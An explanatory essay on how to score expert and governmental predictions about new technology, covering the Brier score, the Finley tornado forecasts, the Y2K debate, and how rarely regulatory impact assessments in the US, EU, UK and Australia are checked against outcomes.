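# Checking Expert Predictions About New Technology Against What Happened

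## What does it take to score a piece of policy advice?

Before a government licenses a new crop, sets rules for social media or restricts the release of an AI model, officials want to know what the technology will do and what a rule would cost. Some years later the answers are more or less known, and anyone could compare them with what the advisers said. Meteorologists have argued since the 1880s about how to score weather forecasts. Policy advice is harder to check, partly because advisers often phrase their predictions so loosely that no outcome could contradict them.

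The advice reaches governments in three main forms: impact assessments, expert testimony and foresight exercises.

An impact assessment is an official document in which an agency estimates the effects of a proposed rule before adopting it. In the United States, the agency that wants the rule prepares the assessment, sometimes through consultants, and the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, reviews it. Harrington and Morgenstern (2004), in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, trace the requirement to 1981, when the Reagan administration imposed it on every "major" federal regulation. The agency has to explain why the rule is needed, discuss alternatives, estimate the costs and benefits of each, and defend its choice. Those estimates can decide whether a rule goes ahead and how strict it is, though not always. The US Clean Air Act forbids officials to consider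 cost when they set air-quality standards, but they write the assessments anyway.

Expert testimony is what scientists, executives and other specialists tell a legislative committee. Witnesses often have a stake in the result. Amodei (2023) was head of Anthropic when he addressed a US Senate subcommittee on AI regulation in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, and any such regulation would cover his company. Testimony can influence how a great deal of money is spent. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem held 35 hearings on the Year 2000 computer bug. Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), says that testimony and research had convinced its members the threat was real.

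Foresight exercises are organised official attempts to describe or forecast future technology. Science ministries and research agencies usually run them, often with a Delphi survey, in which experts give forecasts in several rounds and see the group's answers in between. These exercises inform slower decisions, such as which fields of research get public money.

Scoring a piece of policy advice here means comparing the effects it predicted with the real ones. This is called an outcome test, and it is the only kind of test that measures accuracy. Advice can also be graded without looking at what happened. In what Harrington and Morgenstern call a content test, the grader checks whether the agency included everything a good analysis should have. The economist Robert Hahn and colleagues "scored" 48 American assessments this way, with a checklist. In a function test, the grader checks whether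 the document changed the decision.

### From a warning to a forecast

A claim is scorable if it has a defined event or quantity, a date, a probability or range, and a source that will settle it. Real statements usually have only some of these. *AI Could Eliminate 100 Million US Jobs Within a Decade* (Rowe, 2025) repeats a number and a deadline from a government report, but "could" would still be true if no jobs were lost. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, Amodei told senators in 2023 that the AI systems of "two to three years" later posed a "substantial risk" of enabling many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. One listener might take "substantial" to mean 5 percent and another 50 percent. The claim was also about what AI would make possible, so the absence of an attack wouldn't refute it.

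*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) came closer to being scorable. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads a small research nonprofit, gave about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. The forecast has a probability and a date, but no agreed test for "the whole process". It is unclear, for example, whether the forecast would count as correct if a few humans still chose the projects. The companies might also be the only ones able to tell whether it had come true.

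Here is an invented sentence of the kind heard in hearings, with three attempts to repair it:

1. AI could soon wipe out a lot of entry-level jobs.
2. Unemployment among young Americans will rise sharply by the end of 2028.
3. The US unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24 will be at least 12 percent in December 2028.
4. There is a 30 percent chance that the seasonally adjusted rate for that group and month will be at least 12 percent, in the figure the Bureau of Labor Statistics first publishes.

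The details in the last version are resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. It includes "first publishes" because statisticians revise their figures. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a running test of AI systems' forecasting ability, instead settles its data questions by the latest available value. Either rule works as long as the forecaster knows which one applies.

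Version 4 leaves out AI, though. A recession could push youth unemployment past 12 percent even if AI had no effect, and the witness might fairly object that this isn't what they meant. A closer measure would follow young workers in the occupations where employers use AI most, but somebody would have to collect those figures. Roll Call reported in *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) that a bipartisan pair of senators was pushing for more and better data on AI and the workforce in July 2026. Until such data exist, forecasters have to choose between the question people care about and one they can settle.

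### The Brier score

Once the probabilities and outcomes are known, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between them, with lower scores being better.

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect record scores 0. Answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong every time scores 1.

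Suppose a witness makes four forecasts about a new law on social media platforms, and only the first event happens. The table also shows the forecasts of a colleague who rounds every probability to 0 or 100 percent, and a constant forecast of 25 percent.

| Event | Happened? | Witness's probability | Witness's squared gap | Colleague's squared gap | Squared gap for a constant 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
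| Regulator issues the final rule by June | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| First-year costs exceed $200 million | No | 70% | 0.49 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| A court suspends the rule within a year | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| A large platform leaves the market | No | 10% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.1375 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The witness and the colleague leaned the right way on the same three events out of four. Somebody who says "no" to everything also gets three out of four, so a raw hit rate can't tell the three apart. The Brier score separates the witness from the other two, because the colleague was certain about the costs and was wrong. But with only four forecasts, one outcome can change the score a lot. If costs had gone over $200 million, the witness's score would have improved from 0.14 to 0.04, with no change in skill.

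Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters couldn't game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that under other schemes it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to study the weather. Scoring by the squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, removes that incentive. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70 percent chance, stating 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 100 percent gives 0.30, and stating 50 percent gives 0.25. Statisticians call this kind of score "strictly proper" because any number other than the forecaster's true belief has a worse expected score.

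Impact assessments mostly contain amounts of money, which have to be scored differently. If an agency gives 80 percent ranges, about eight in ten of the true figures should fall inside them. For single figures, researchers have used a cruder test, counting a cost estimate as accurate if it fell within 25 percent of the real cost.

### Calibration and the tornado problem

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Checking it means grouping forecasts by stated probability and counting how often the event happened in each group. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts. It rained half the time when forecasters gave rain a chance of 80 percent or more, and 7 percent of the time when they gave it less than 20 percent. So the forecasters could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but their probabilities were too high and needed adjusting.

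A forecast can be well calibrated and still be useless. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated over the long run but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A constant forecast is useful as a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. In Brier's example, ten actual forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant 30 percent, the true frequency in that sample, scored 0.42. (Brier's original formula counts the gap for both "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double what the formula above would give.) Nobody knows the true frequency in advance, however, and a constant 20 percent, standing in for a guess from past climate records, scored 0.44.

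An older case made meteorologists take baselines seriously. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting, which *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs. Finley had made 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6 percent were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2 percent of the time.

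| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's forecasts had some value, since he caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes and always forecasting "no tornado" would have caught none. Gilbert proposed a measure that removes the hits expected by chance, and Finley scores 0.216 out of 1 on it. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes Finley caught and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm, which gives 0.523. Which figure is right depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed tornado, and no one can settle that by arithmetic.

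Advice about rare disasters is hard to grade by hit rate, because an expert who always says a new technology will cause no catastrophe will have a very high hit rate until one happens.

Finley also had trouble with the reports he used to check his forecasts. His criteria for counting a tornado were strict. There had to be a funnel cloud, with its path clearly inside the district, during the forecast period. But he admitted that his reporting stations, though more than 800, were too few to cover the ground. If a tornado occurred and nobody reported it, a forecast of "no tornado" would have been scored as correct.

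### Forecasts, conditions and causes

The forecasts discussed so far have the form "X will happen". Policy advice more often contains conditional forecasts, which say what will happen if a stated condition is met, such as a law being passed. If the condition isn't met, the grader has to discard the forecast.

A prediction is even harder to score when its condition is only partly met. When Sweden banned chlorinated solvents, the industry threatened to close plants and move abroad. Harrington and Morgenstern cite a later study by the economist Thomas Sterner, who found that almost no plants closed. But regulators had exempted plants that made a third of all output. The threat was probably a bad forecast, but the ban the industry had warned about never took full effect.

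One way to get conditional forecasts is to calculate them from forecasts about pairs of events. Karger and colleagues ask AI systems for the probability of each combination of outcomes for two events, then divide to get the conditional probabilities. Say a forecaster gives a law a 40 percent chance of passing, and a 10 percent chance of passing and being followed by factory closures. The chance of closures if the law passes is then 10/40, or 25 percent. If the forecaster also gives a 6 percent chance that the law fails and factories close, the chance of closures if it fails is 6/60, or 10 percent.

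The 15-point difference between the two numbers doesn't show that the law would cause closures. Legislators may be more likely to pass the law when the industry is already in trouble. In that case, closures would be more common when the law passes even if the law had no effect on them.

A causal claim about a policy compares what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy and can't be observed. Harrington and Morgenstern give the example of electronic fuel injection, which spread during the 1980s from a few high-performance cars to the whole American industry. It is hard to say whether its cost should count as a cost of the 1970 Clean Air Act, because fuel-economy rules from about the same time, or ordinary competition, might have spread it just as fast. Even complete spending records from every carmaker wouldn't settle the question. Somebody has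 to model the counterfactual or find a comparison group that approximates it.

This matters because the main numbers in an impact assessment are causal claims. "The rule will cost $200 million" means that firms will spend $200 million more than they would have without it.

### The Year 2000 bug

Some forecasts change their own outcome. If a warning leads people to prevent the harm, it will look wrong afterwards. The standard example is the Year 2000 bug. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900, and experts warned of failures in banks, power grids and hospitals. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations, and worldwide estimates run to $500 billion. Very little broke when the date arrived.

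In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) thinks it would be a bad mistake to mark the Y2K warnings wrong, although a grader who compared them with the outcome would do so. Martyn Thomas had led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, so he is hardly neutral, but his cases are specific. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, the reactor shut down. Some faults also went unfixed. A program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

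In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the economist John Quiggin argues instead that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems, but thinks that for most systems it would have been enough to fix faults as they appeared. His best evidence comes from places that prepared less. Italy was by general agreement the least prepared of the rich countries. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and one British business group advised travellers to stay away. Italy was fine, and so was Eastern Europe, which had done little or nothing to prepare.

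Italy is a less clean counterfactual than Quiggin suggests. Thomas reproduces figures on 1999 spending that work out at $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States, so Italy did about half as much rather than nothing. Late starters also gained from the early ones, because suppliers had corrected their products and automated tools had cut the cost of repair from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. Quiggin answers that Australia could then have waited too. That's a fair point for Australia, but some countries had to start early for the others to benefit.

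The forecasts of serious disruption in unprepared countries failed, and the Senate committee admitted some surprise at how little went wrong abroad. It is still unclear whether America needed to spend $100 billion. The committee concluded that the spending was necessary, but its members were in effect judging their own work, and Slate noted that their report avoided looking deeply into the question. Quiggin found no serious ex post evaluation (a study of what the programme did after it took effect) in any country.

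At least one part of the Y2K warning could be scored without knowing what would have happened if nobody had acted. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines, would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing suggested that the figure was 0.001 percent. The early projection was at least 2,000 times too high, and engineers could find that out before the date arrived, regardless of how much anyone had spent. A warning can be scored even if it averts the disaster, as long as it has parts that can be checked separately like this one, or gives one probability for places that act and another for places that don't.

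Policy advice is hard to score if every side can claim that the outcome proved it right. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that when the day came, "everyone claimed victory". In Quiggin's account, those who had called for a full repair programme ran little risk, because they could always credit the repairs for a quiet New Year.

Graders can also introduce error through hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it. The quiet New Year made the Y2K warnings look foolish and the sceptics wise, but a week of blackouts would have done the reverse. Quiggin has a partial defence because he published a column called "Y2k bug may never bite" in September 1999, but few graders have a record like that. A grader who knows the outcome will find it hard to decide what "substantial risk" meant in 2023 without being influenced by what happened later. It is safer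 to have witnesses state a probability and resolution criteria when they give their advice. Failing that, someone who hasn't seen the outcome can translate their words into probabilities before scoring begins.

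## Do governments go back and check their impact assessments?

Governments rarely compare the figures in their impact assessments with what happened. When officials review a rule, they usually consider whether they could make it cheaper or drop it. An impact assessment should be easier to check than a warning about the Year 2000 bug, because it contains figures, the agency publishes it before the rule takes effect, and in many countries officials must review the rule some years later.

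In 2005, the US Office of Management and Budget thought it "remarkable how few" federal rules anyone had checked after they took effect, considering how many the government issues. Its report to Congress, *Validating Regulatory Analysis*, describes an ex ante estimate (one made before a rule takes effect) as "no more than an informed guess". Officials searched the literature and asked the public for studies of the actual costs or benefits of federal rules. They found studies of 47 rules, issued between 1975 and 1996. Thirteen of these were pesticide bans or restrictions, all studied by one researcher. None of the follow-up studies came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), although its rules accounted for most of the costs and benefits in the office's totals.

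### What American law requires

US presidents have ordered agencies to review old rules since 1978. As Wiener and Ribeiro (2016) recount in *Environmental Regulation Going Retro*, Jimmy Carter's order also required agencies to plan in advance how they would evaluate each new regulation, which would have made it easier to check their predictions. Ronald Reagan left this requirement out of his 1981 order. Bill Clinton and Barack Obama both told agencies to keep reviewing their rules, and Obama made them report progress twice a year, but neither restored Carter's requirement.

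Congress also requires agencies, under Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act, to review within ten years any rule with a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses and other small organisations. The review is meant to reduce the burden on these organisations, so an agency can comply without looking at its old estimates.

Agencies often don't comply with section 610. *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* (2022), from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, looked at 14 major rules from fiscal year 2012. Six were due for a section 610 review, and agencies had reviewed one. The rules were only about ten years old, so some of the other reviews may have been late rather than skipped. Even completed reviews don't necessarily test the original forecasts. Wiener and Ribeiro read the six that the EPA completed between August 2011 and January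 2016. Most of the reports were short, averaging six pages, and all six reviews concluded that the rule was still needed. None compared the original estimates with the real costs and benefits.

Attempts to improve on this have had little force. In 2014 the Administrative Conference, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that they consider doubts about the original estimates when choosing which rules to review, but it can't make them do so. The Evidence Act of 2018 made large agencies appoint evaluation officers and publish evaluation plans, but didn't require those plans to cover the accuracy of impact assessments. A 2015 bill from Senators James Lankford and Heidi Heitkamp would have gone further by making agencies plan the later review when they wrote a major rule, much as Carter had wanted. Congress didn't pass it or the later versions known as the SMART Act.

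In 2025 the White House put still more emphasis on cutting rules. In January, President Trump ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. In February, he gave them 60 days to list rules that were unlawful, too costly or at odds with his policies. Neither order required agencies to compare forecasts with outcomes.

### Why looking for rules to cut doesn't test the forecast

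Federal agencies use the term "retrospective review" loosely, for any official re-examination of an existing rule. They told the Government Accountability Office, which audits them for Congress, that they had completed about 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. The auditors often couldn't tell what the reviews had involved, because agencies had written little or nothing down.

Wiener and Ribeiro learned more from the EPA's progress reports from January 2012 to January 2016. The agency listed 55 "retrospective review initiatives" and had finished 20 of them. Fifteen ended in things like new guidance, a changed website or a webinar, and four led to changes in rules. Only one checked earlier estimates, and it covered costs alone.

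In 2014 the EPA published a study comparing the predicted and actual costs of five rules. It was meant to be the first of a series, but two years later one of its authors told Wiener and Ribeiro that the agency wasn't planning any more. One of the five rules covered methyl bromide, a pesticide that strawberry growers used on their fields. The study found that the agency had lacked good data on how much of their crop growers would lose by switching to something else, and might have overestimated costs as a result. When the EPA proposed its next methyl bromide rule in 2015, it didn't mention the study and offered no new data on crop losses.

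Even a careful review can miss a bad forecast if its purpose is to decide whether to keep the rule. Take an invented rule that makes factories install filters, which last 20 years. (The figures ignore discounting.)

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the filters, once | $300 million | $600 million |
| Running them, per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Benefits to health, per year | $40 million | $30 million |
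| Net benefit over 20 years | $300 million | −$200 million |

The forecast was wrong by half a billion dollars, and with hindsight the government shouldn't have adopted the rule. But suppose officials review it after five years. The factories have already paid for the filters, so repeal would save $10 million a year in running costs but lose $30 million a year in benefits, and officials should keep the rule. If they report only that it "remains justified", nobody will learn that the agency got the price of filters wrong by a factor of two, and the agency may repeat the mistake in its next assessment. Officials can also repeal a rule whose costs they predicted perfectly.

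The rules chosen for review may also be atypical, because officials who want savings will start with the ones businesses complain about. The savings they announce are forecasts too. The Obama administration put the net savings from its reviews at $28 billion over five years. Wiener and Ribeiro point out that such figures may be inaccurate if agencies compare the revised rule with the old rule's predicted cost rather than its actual cost.

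### The European Union

The EU has a more elaborate system. In 2013 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, committed to evaluating an existing law before assessing the effects of changing it, a principle called "evaluate first". Ideally each evaluation would check the predictions in the last impact assessment and supply evidence for the next.

Van Golen and van Voorst (2016), in *Towards a regulatory cycle?*, collected 309 evaluations of EU laws from 2000 to 2014 and found that ten had used an earlier impact assessment. This figure makes the Commission look slightly worse than it should, because the Commission only developed its impact assessment system in the early 2000s, so many of the older laws will have had no assessment to check. They also found that 33 of 225 impact assessments for updated laws had used an evaluation, a low share that the lack of early assessments doesn't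 explain. Evaluations were used only when the Commission had finished them before starting the new assessment.

Two years later, the European Court of Auditors examined four Commission departments and concluded in *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) that the system compared well with those of most member states. But 69 of 85 reviews were late, and the average delay across the sample was just over a year. Of 34 recent laws, 32 contained a clause requiring a review, but the wording was often too vague to show what kind or to oblige anyone to look at the original forecast. Lawmakers had asked for a "review", a "review of all elements" or a "report on the implementation and impact", and the EU institutions had no agreed definitions of these terms.

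The auditors also give an example of the Commission ignoring one of its own reviews. A November 2013 review of its rules for approving new cars acknowledged that the official emissions test might not reflect real driving, so cars on the road could be polluting more than the law allowed. The Commission's impact assessment for a new vehicle emissions law, published two months later, didn't take this finding into account. The Volkswagen "Dieselgate" emissions scandal broke in September 2015.

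The Commission's own figures for compliance with "evaluate first" have since improved, rising from 72 percent in 2021 to almost 90 percent in 2022, according to Gibson and Kenche's *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (2023). But the Commission can comply by running the evaluation and the new impact assessment at the same time, and in 2022 it produced only eight stand-alone evaluations against 70 impact assessments. The evaluations are also often poor. *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cites a finding by the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board that at most a third of evaluations of laws up for amendment were good enough to inform the next assessment. The board checks every impact assessment but only selected evaluations, according to the OECD's 2025 profile of the EU.

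The Commission has also proposed important laws without an impact assessment, which leaves future evaluators no official forecast to test. In recent years, about 60 percent of its proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure have had one. In 2025 it issued eight "omnibus" packages to simplify existing law, covering areas such as digital rules, chemicals and defence, and none had an impact assessment. The Commission said the packages were urgent and politically important. After complaints, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, found that the Commission had not properly justified using the exemption for urgent matters and had not consulted adequately.

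Even when an assessment exists, it may describe a different law from the one that passed. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, can rewrite a proposal heavily, and Bruegel reports that they have assessed only a handful of their own amendments. If costs turn out higher than forecast, an evaluator has to work out whether the Commission predicted badly or lawmakers changed the proposal after the forecast. The exemptions in the Swedish solvent ban caused much the same difficulty.

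### Britain, Australia and the wider OECD

British law is stricter on paper than American law. Under a 2015 act, ministers who make regulations affecting business must either include a duty to review them, usually within five years, or publish a statement explaining why a review isn't appropriate. The main reason for an exemption is that the rule is expected to affect business by less than £5 million a year. The department that made the rule writes the "post-implementation review", and an independent watchdog, the Regulatory Policy Committee, judges whether the evidence supports the review's conclusions. Stephen Gibson chairs that committee, so he knows the system well and has some interest in people taking it seriously.

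Gibson and Kenche report that departments have completed fewer than 40 percent of these reviews on time since 2018. In 2023 the National Audit Office found 63 overdue reviews in the environment department. The minister, Thérèse Coffey, conceded to Parliament that the backlog was unacceptable and promised to try to clear it by the end of 2024. Another watchdog found that 82 percent of environmental regulations had no published review, though that count appears to include some that weren't yet due for one.

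Ministers sometimes decide to change a policy before the review of it is finished. In February 2021 the government decided to double England's 5p charge for plastic carrier bags and extend it to small shops. The department finished its review of the 5p charge three months later, and the Regulatory Policy Committee rated the review not fit for purpose.

Australia does much better, completing close to 100 percent of required reviews. The government publishes a list of overdue reviews, and the prime minister follows up with the ministers responsible. But Australia mostly requires reviews for rules with a substantial or widespread effect on the economy, so there are fewer to do. In 2016, Wiener and Ribeiro found only four completed evaluations of Australian environmental laws and regulations.

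Gibson and Kenche cite OECD figures from 2021. Around 90 percent of the countries surveyed required some form of assessment before making a rule, and 60 percent required some form of evaluation afterwards, but only one in four had systematic requirements. The share that test their forecasts is probably smaller. The OECD collects its data through questionnaires that officials fill in. Wiener and Ribeiro complain that the questionnaire for its 2015 report used at least seven different terms for a review, and that the OECD then added the answers together.

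### Why reviews don't happen

One well-supported explanation is that the data don't exist by the time anyone wants to check a forecast. The Court of Auditors found that nine of the 34 recent EU laws had no clause requiring member states to monitor the effects, and that two thirds of the finished reviews it examined reported gaps or weaknesses in their data. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee has rated more than one in five monitoring plans weak or very weak. Checking is even harder for outsiders. The American Action Forum researchers looked at whether outsiders could do the checking that agencies hadn't done, and concluded that it would be very hard, partly because the original assessments often didn't state their assumptions. Some also gave only a 30-year total, which can't be compared with results from the first ten years.

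Missing data can't fully explain why impact assessments go unchecked, because governments choose whether to collect the data. An agency that expected someone to check its forecast would have a reason to write a monitoring plan at the start.

Agencies tend to blame a lack of money and staff, and they have repeatedly told American auditors so. A serious evaluation does take a lot of work, especially estimating what would have happened without the rule. But the EPA made 113 rule revisions in about eighteen months in the 1990s, and it found the staff for its 55 initiatives under Obama. Since it had people to look at old rules when a president wanted cuts, the shortage looks more like a matter of priorities than of budgets.

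Officials also have little incentive to carry out reviews. British ministers face no penalty for missing the legal deadline, and American Action Forum found no penalty under section 610 either. Finished reviews often get no prompt response. Of 77 reviews that the Commission sent to EU lawmakers, the Parliament reacted to 17 within six months and the Council to 27. In Britain, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee, finished reviews very rarely lead to any change in the rule. Australia is the best evidence for this explanation, since ministers there face consequences for being late and the reviews get done. But it's only one country, and Gibson and Kenche know about the prime minister's role from a conversation with the head of the office in charge.

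Gibson and Kenche think political risk also puts ministers off, because a review may show that a minister's policy failed or that the department's forecast was badly wrong. Bruegel describes a similar reluctance in Brussels to follow up evaluations of chemicals or food safety laws, because that would reopen long and bitter negotiations. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly the judgment of people who know the system. If fear of embarrassment were the main cause, departments would skip reviews of controversial rules more often than reviews of dull ones, and neither work makes that comparison. As one remedy, Australia announced a centre for evaluation in its Treasury in 2023. The centre can evaluate contentious policies together with the agencies that run them, so that no agency has to judge itself alone.

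### Which rules are worth checking?

Some reviews aren't worth doing. Wiener and Ribeiro, who want far more checking than happens now, think that a duty to evaluate every rule in full could be excessive or produce empty paperwork. They would have officials first consider whether the likely lessons justify the cost of a review. For minor rules they often won't, and Britain's £5 million threshold rests on similar reasoning. Gibson and Kenche warn that a premature review may be worse than none, because it uses up resources and gets in the way of a better one later.

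Between 1981 and 1998, the EPA issued 101 "economically significant" rules, which broadly means rules with an effect of $100 million a year or more. The Government Accountability Office found later studies of only five of them.

Small rules can be worth checking too. An agency may use the same methods for large and small rules, and a modest sample could show whether those methods work. Wiener and Ribeiro suggest choosing some rules for what governments could learn from them and adding a random selection, so that governments can draw conclusions about rules in general. The EPA planned to use random sampling within categories of rule to choose its later cost studies, but it stopped after the first.

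## When impact assessments were checked, how accurate were they?

In the largest American comparison of forecasts with outcomes, most estimates were off by more than a quarter. Agencies overestimated the benefits of their rules far more often than they underestimated them. They overestimated some costs and underestimated others, and researchers still disagree about which was more common.

### The 47 rules

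In 2005 the Office of Management and Budget gathered 47 US federal rules whose costs and benefits had been estimated both before and after they took effect. For each rule, a federal agency had published estimates beforehand, and an academic or government body had published its own after the rule had been in effect for several years. The office thought this was the largest such collection yet assembled for US federal regulation. Eighteen of the rules came from the EPA, 13 from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), eight from the road-safety agency NHTSA, six from the Department of Energy and two from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

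The office counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25 percent of it. The office admitted that this cutoff was arbitrary but thought it was a very demanding standard for forecasts of this kind. "Benefits" mostly meant physical quantities, such as lives saved or tons of pollution prevented, so the comparison didn't test the dollar values that agencies put on them.

| | Accurate | Overestimated | Underestimated | Not checked |
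|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 11 | 22 | 14 | 0 |

The ratio in the last row measures what a rule achieved for its cost, for example lives saved per million dollars. If an agency overestimated this ratio, the rule was worse value than predicted.

These tallies ignore the size of the errors. The EPA overestimated the cost of restricting one pesticide on peaches by a factor of 1.5 and the cost of restricting another on strawberries by a factor of 24, and each counts as one overestimate. A large error also doesn't always mean that the decision was wrong. NHTSA overestimated the benefits of the high-mounted brake light by a factor of eight and underestimated its cost by half. The ratio of benefits to cost was therefore a sixteenth of what the agency had predicted, but the light was still very good value.

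### What the tallies hide

Twelve of the 18 "accurate" benefit forecasts were for pesticide bans. The office measured the benefit of a ban by the fall in the pesticide's use, so a forecast that use would stop was correct by definition. This measure doesn't show whether anyone's health improved. The EPA relaxed a thirteenth ban, on aldicarb, and the office counted that forecast as an overestimate. Of the 26 non-pesticide rules whose benefits somebody checked, agencies overestimated the benefits of 18, underestimated those of two and were accurate on six.

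Much of this worse record comes from OSHA, which issued 11 of the 18 rules with overestimated benefits. Six of those 11 findings come from a single study by Si Kyeung Seong and John Mendeloff. Other agencies issued the remaining 14 rules, and they overestimated benefits for seven, underestimated them for two and were accurate for five. These agencies still tended to overestimate, but the tendency is weaker and rests on few cases.

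A different problem affects the benefit-cost ratios for 15 of the 47 rules. No one had checked both the costs and the benefits of these rules, so the office assumed that the agency's forecast was accurate wherever a check was missing. For example, the Department of Energy overestimated the cost of its efficiency standards for room air conditioners by a factor of six or seven. No one had checked the benefits, so the office assumed the benefit forecast was right and recorded the standards as better value than predicted. Assuming that unchecked forecasts were accurate was generous, since fewer than half of the benefit forecasts and fewer than a third of the cost forecasts that researchers did check were accurate.

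To test whether its choices mattered, the office left out the 15 incomplete rules in one test and the 13 pesticide rules in another. Both times, agencies had overestimated the ratio for 47 percent of the remaining rules, the same share as before. The office didn't report the result of leaving out both groups together. Doing so leaves 19 rules, with nine overestimates, four underestimates and six accurate forecasts. Overestimates still outnumber underestimates, but 19 rules from two decades are too few to generalise much from.

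The evidence that agencies overestimate costs is even weaker. Four of the 16 overestimates come from one study of appliance standards. Without those four, there would be 12 overestimates and 12 underestimates.

### Total cost and unit cost

The office borrowed its 25 percent rule from three researchers at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with outcomes for 28 regulations. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated it for only three, which seems to be strong evidence that they exaggerate costs.

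But for EPA and OSHA rules, regulators overestimated unit costs, such as the cost of removing one ton of pollution, about as often as they underestimated them. Their estimates of total costs were often too high because the rules did less than expected. If firms cut pollution by half as much as the agency predicted, they may also spend half as much. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) point out in a working paper of the same title that society then pays less but also gets less benefit.

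They also give a hypothetical rule that shows how much depends on the choice of measure:

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Emissions removed (units per day) | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Total cost per unit removed | $2,667 | $4,000 |

The regulator overestimated the cost per plant, underestimated the cost per unit of pollution and got the total cost exactly right. An industry group, an environmental group and the regulator could therefore each cite a true figure and reach a different conclusion about how accurate the estimates were.

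Graders have disagreed in this way about real rules, such as OSHA's 1970s rule on coke ovens. The industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. Harrington and colleagues treat such cases as overestimates of total cost. The budget office classed the same forecast as an underestimate because the equipment OSHA wanted turned out not to be feasible, which made its true cost higher than OSHA had thought.

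Resources for the Future later commissioned a new set of case studies. It first hoped to reduce bias by studying whole classes of rules, but the data weren't good enough, so it held competitions for research proposals instead. The studies checked eight federal cost forecasts and found that six were too high and two too low. Of 18 forecasts of benefits or effectiveness, ten were too high, six too low and two about right.

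*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), the most careful review of cost forecasts, examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA rules. The researchers could compare total costs for only three rules. The EPA had probably overestimated two and was about right on the third. The researchers found errors in both directions on unit costs, and they declined to say whether the agency's forecasts are generally too high or too low. Two of the three are EPA economists, which gives them inside knowledge and perhaps some sympathy for the forecasters.

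The clearest finding is that firms complied with 10 of the 13 rules in ways the EPA hadn't expected, and the difference was substantial for nearly 70 percent of the rules. An agency that is wrong about how firms will comply can't reliably forecast what a rule will cost, though its errors may sometimes cancel out.

### Where the errors came from

The most popular explanation for excessive cost forecasts is that regulators fail to allow for new technology, according to *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011). One example is the phase-out of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. In 1986 there was no commercial way to make the substitute coolant HFC-134a, but from 1991 most new American cars had it in their air conditioners.

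Regulators often have to show that firms can meet a rule with a known method, and courts may examine the evidence, so regulators can't always assume that somebody will invent a cheaper one. When the EPA set limits on arsenic in drinking water, it left out iron-based filter materials because they were still in pilot research, but many water systems later used them.

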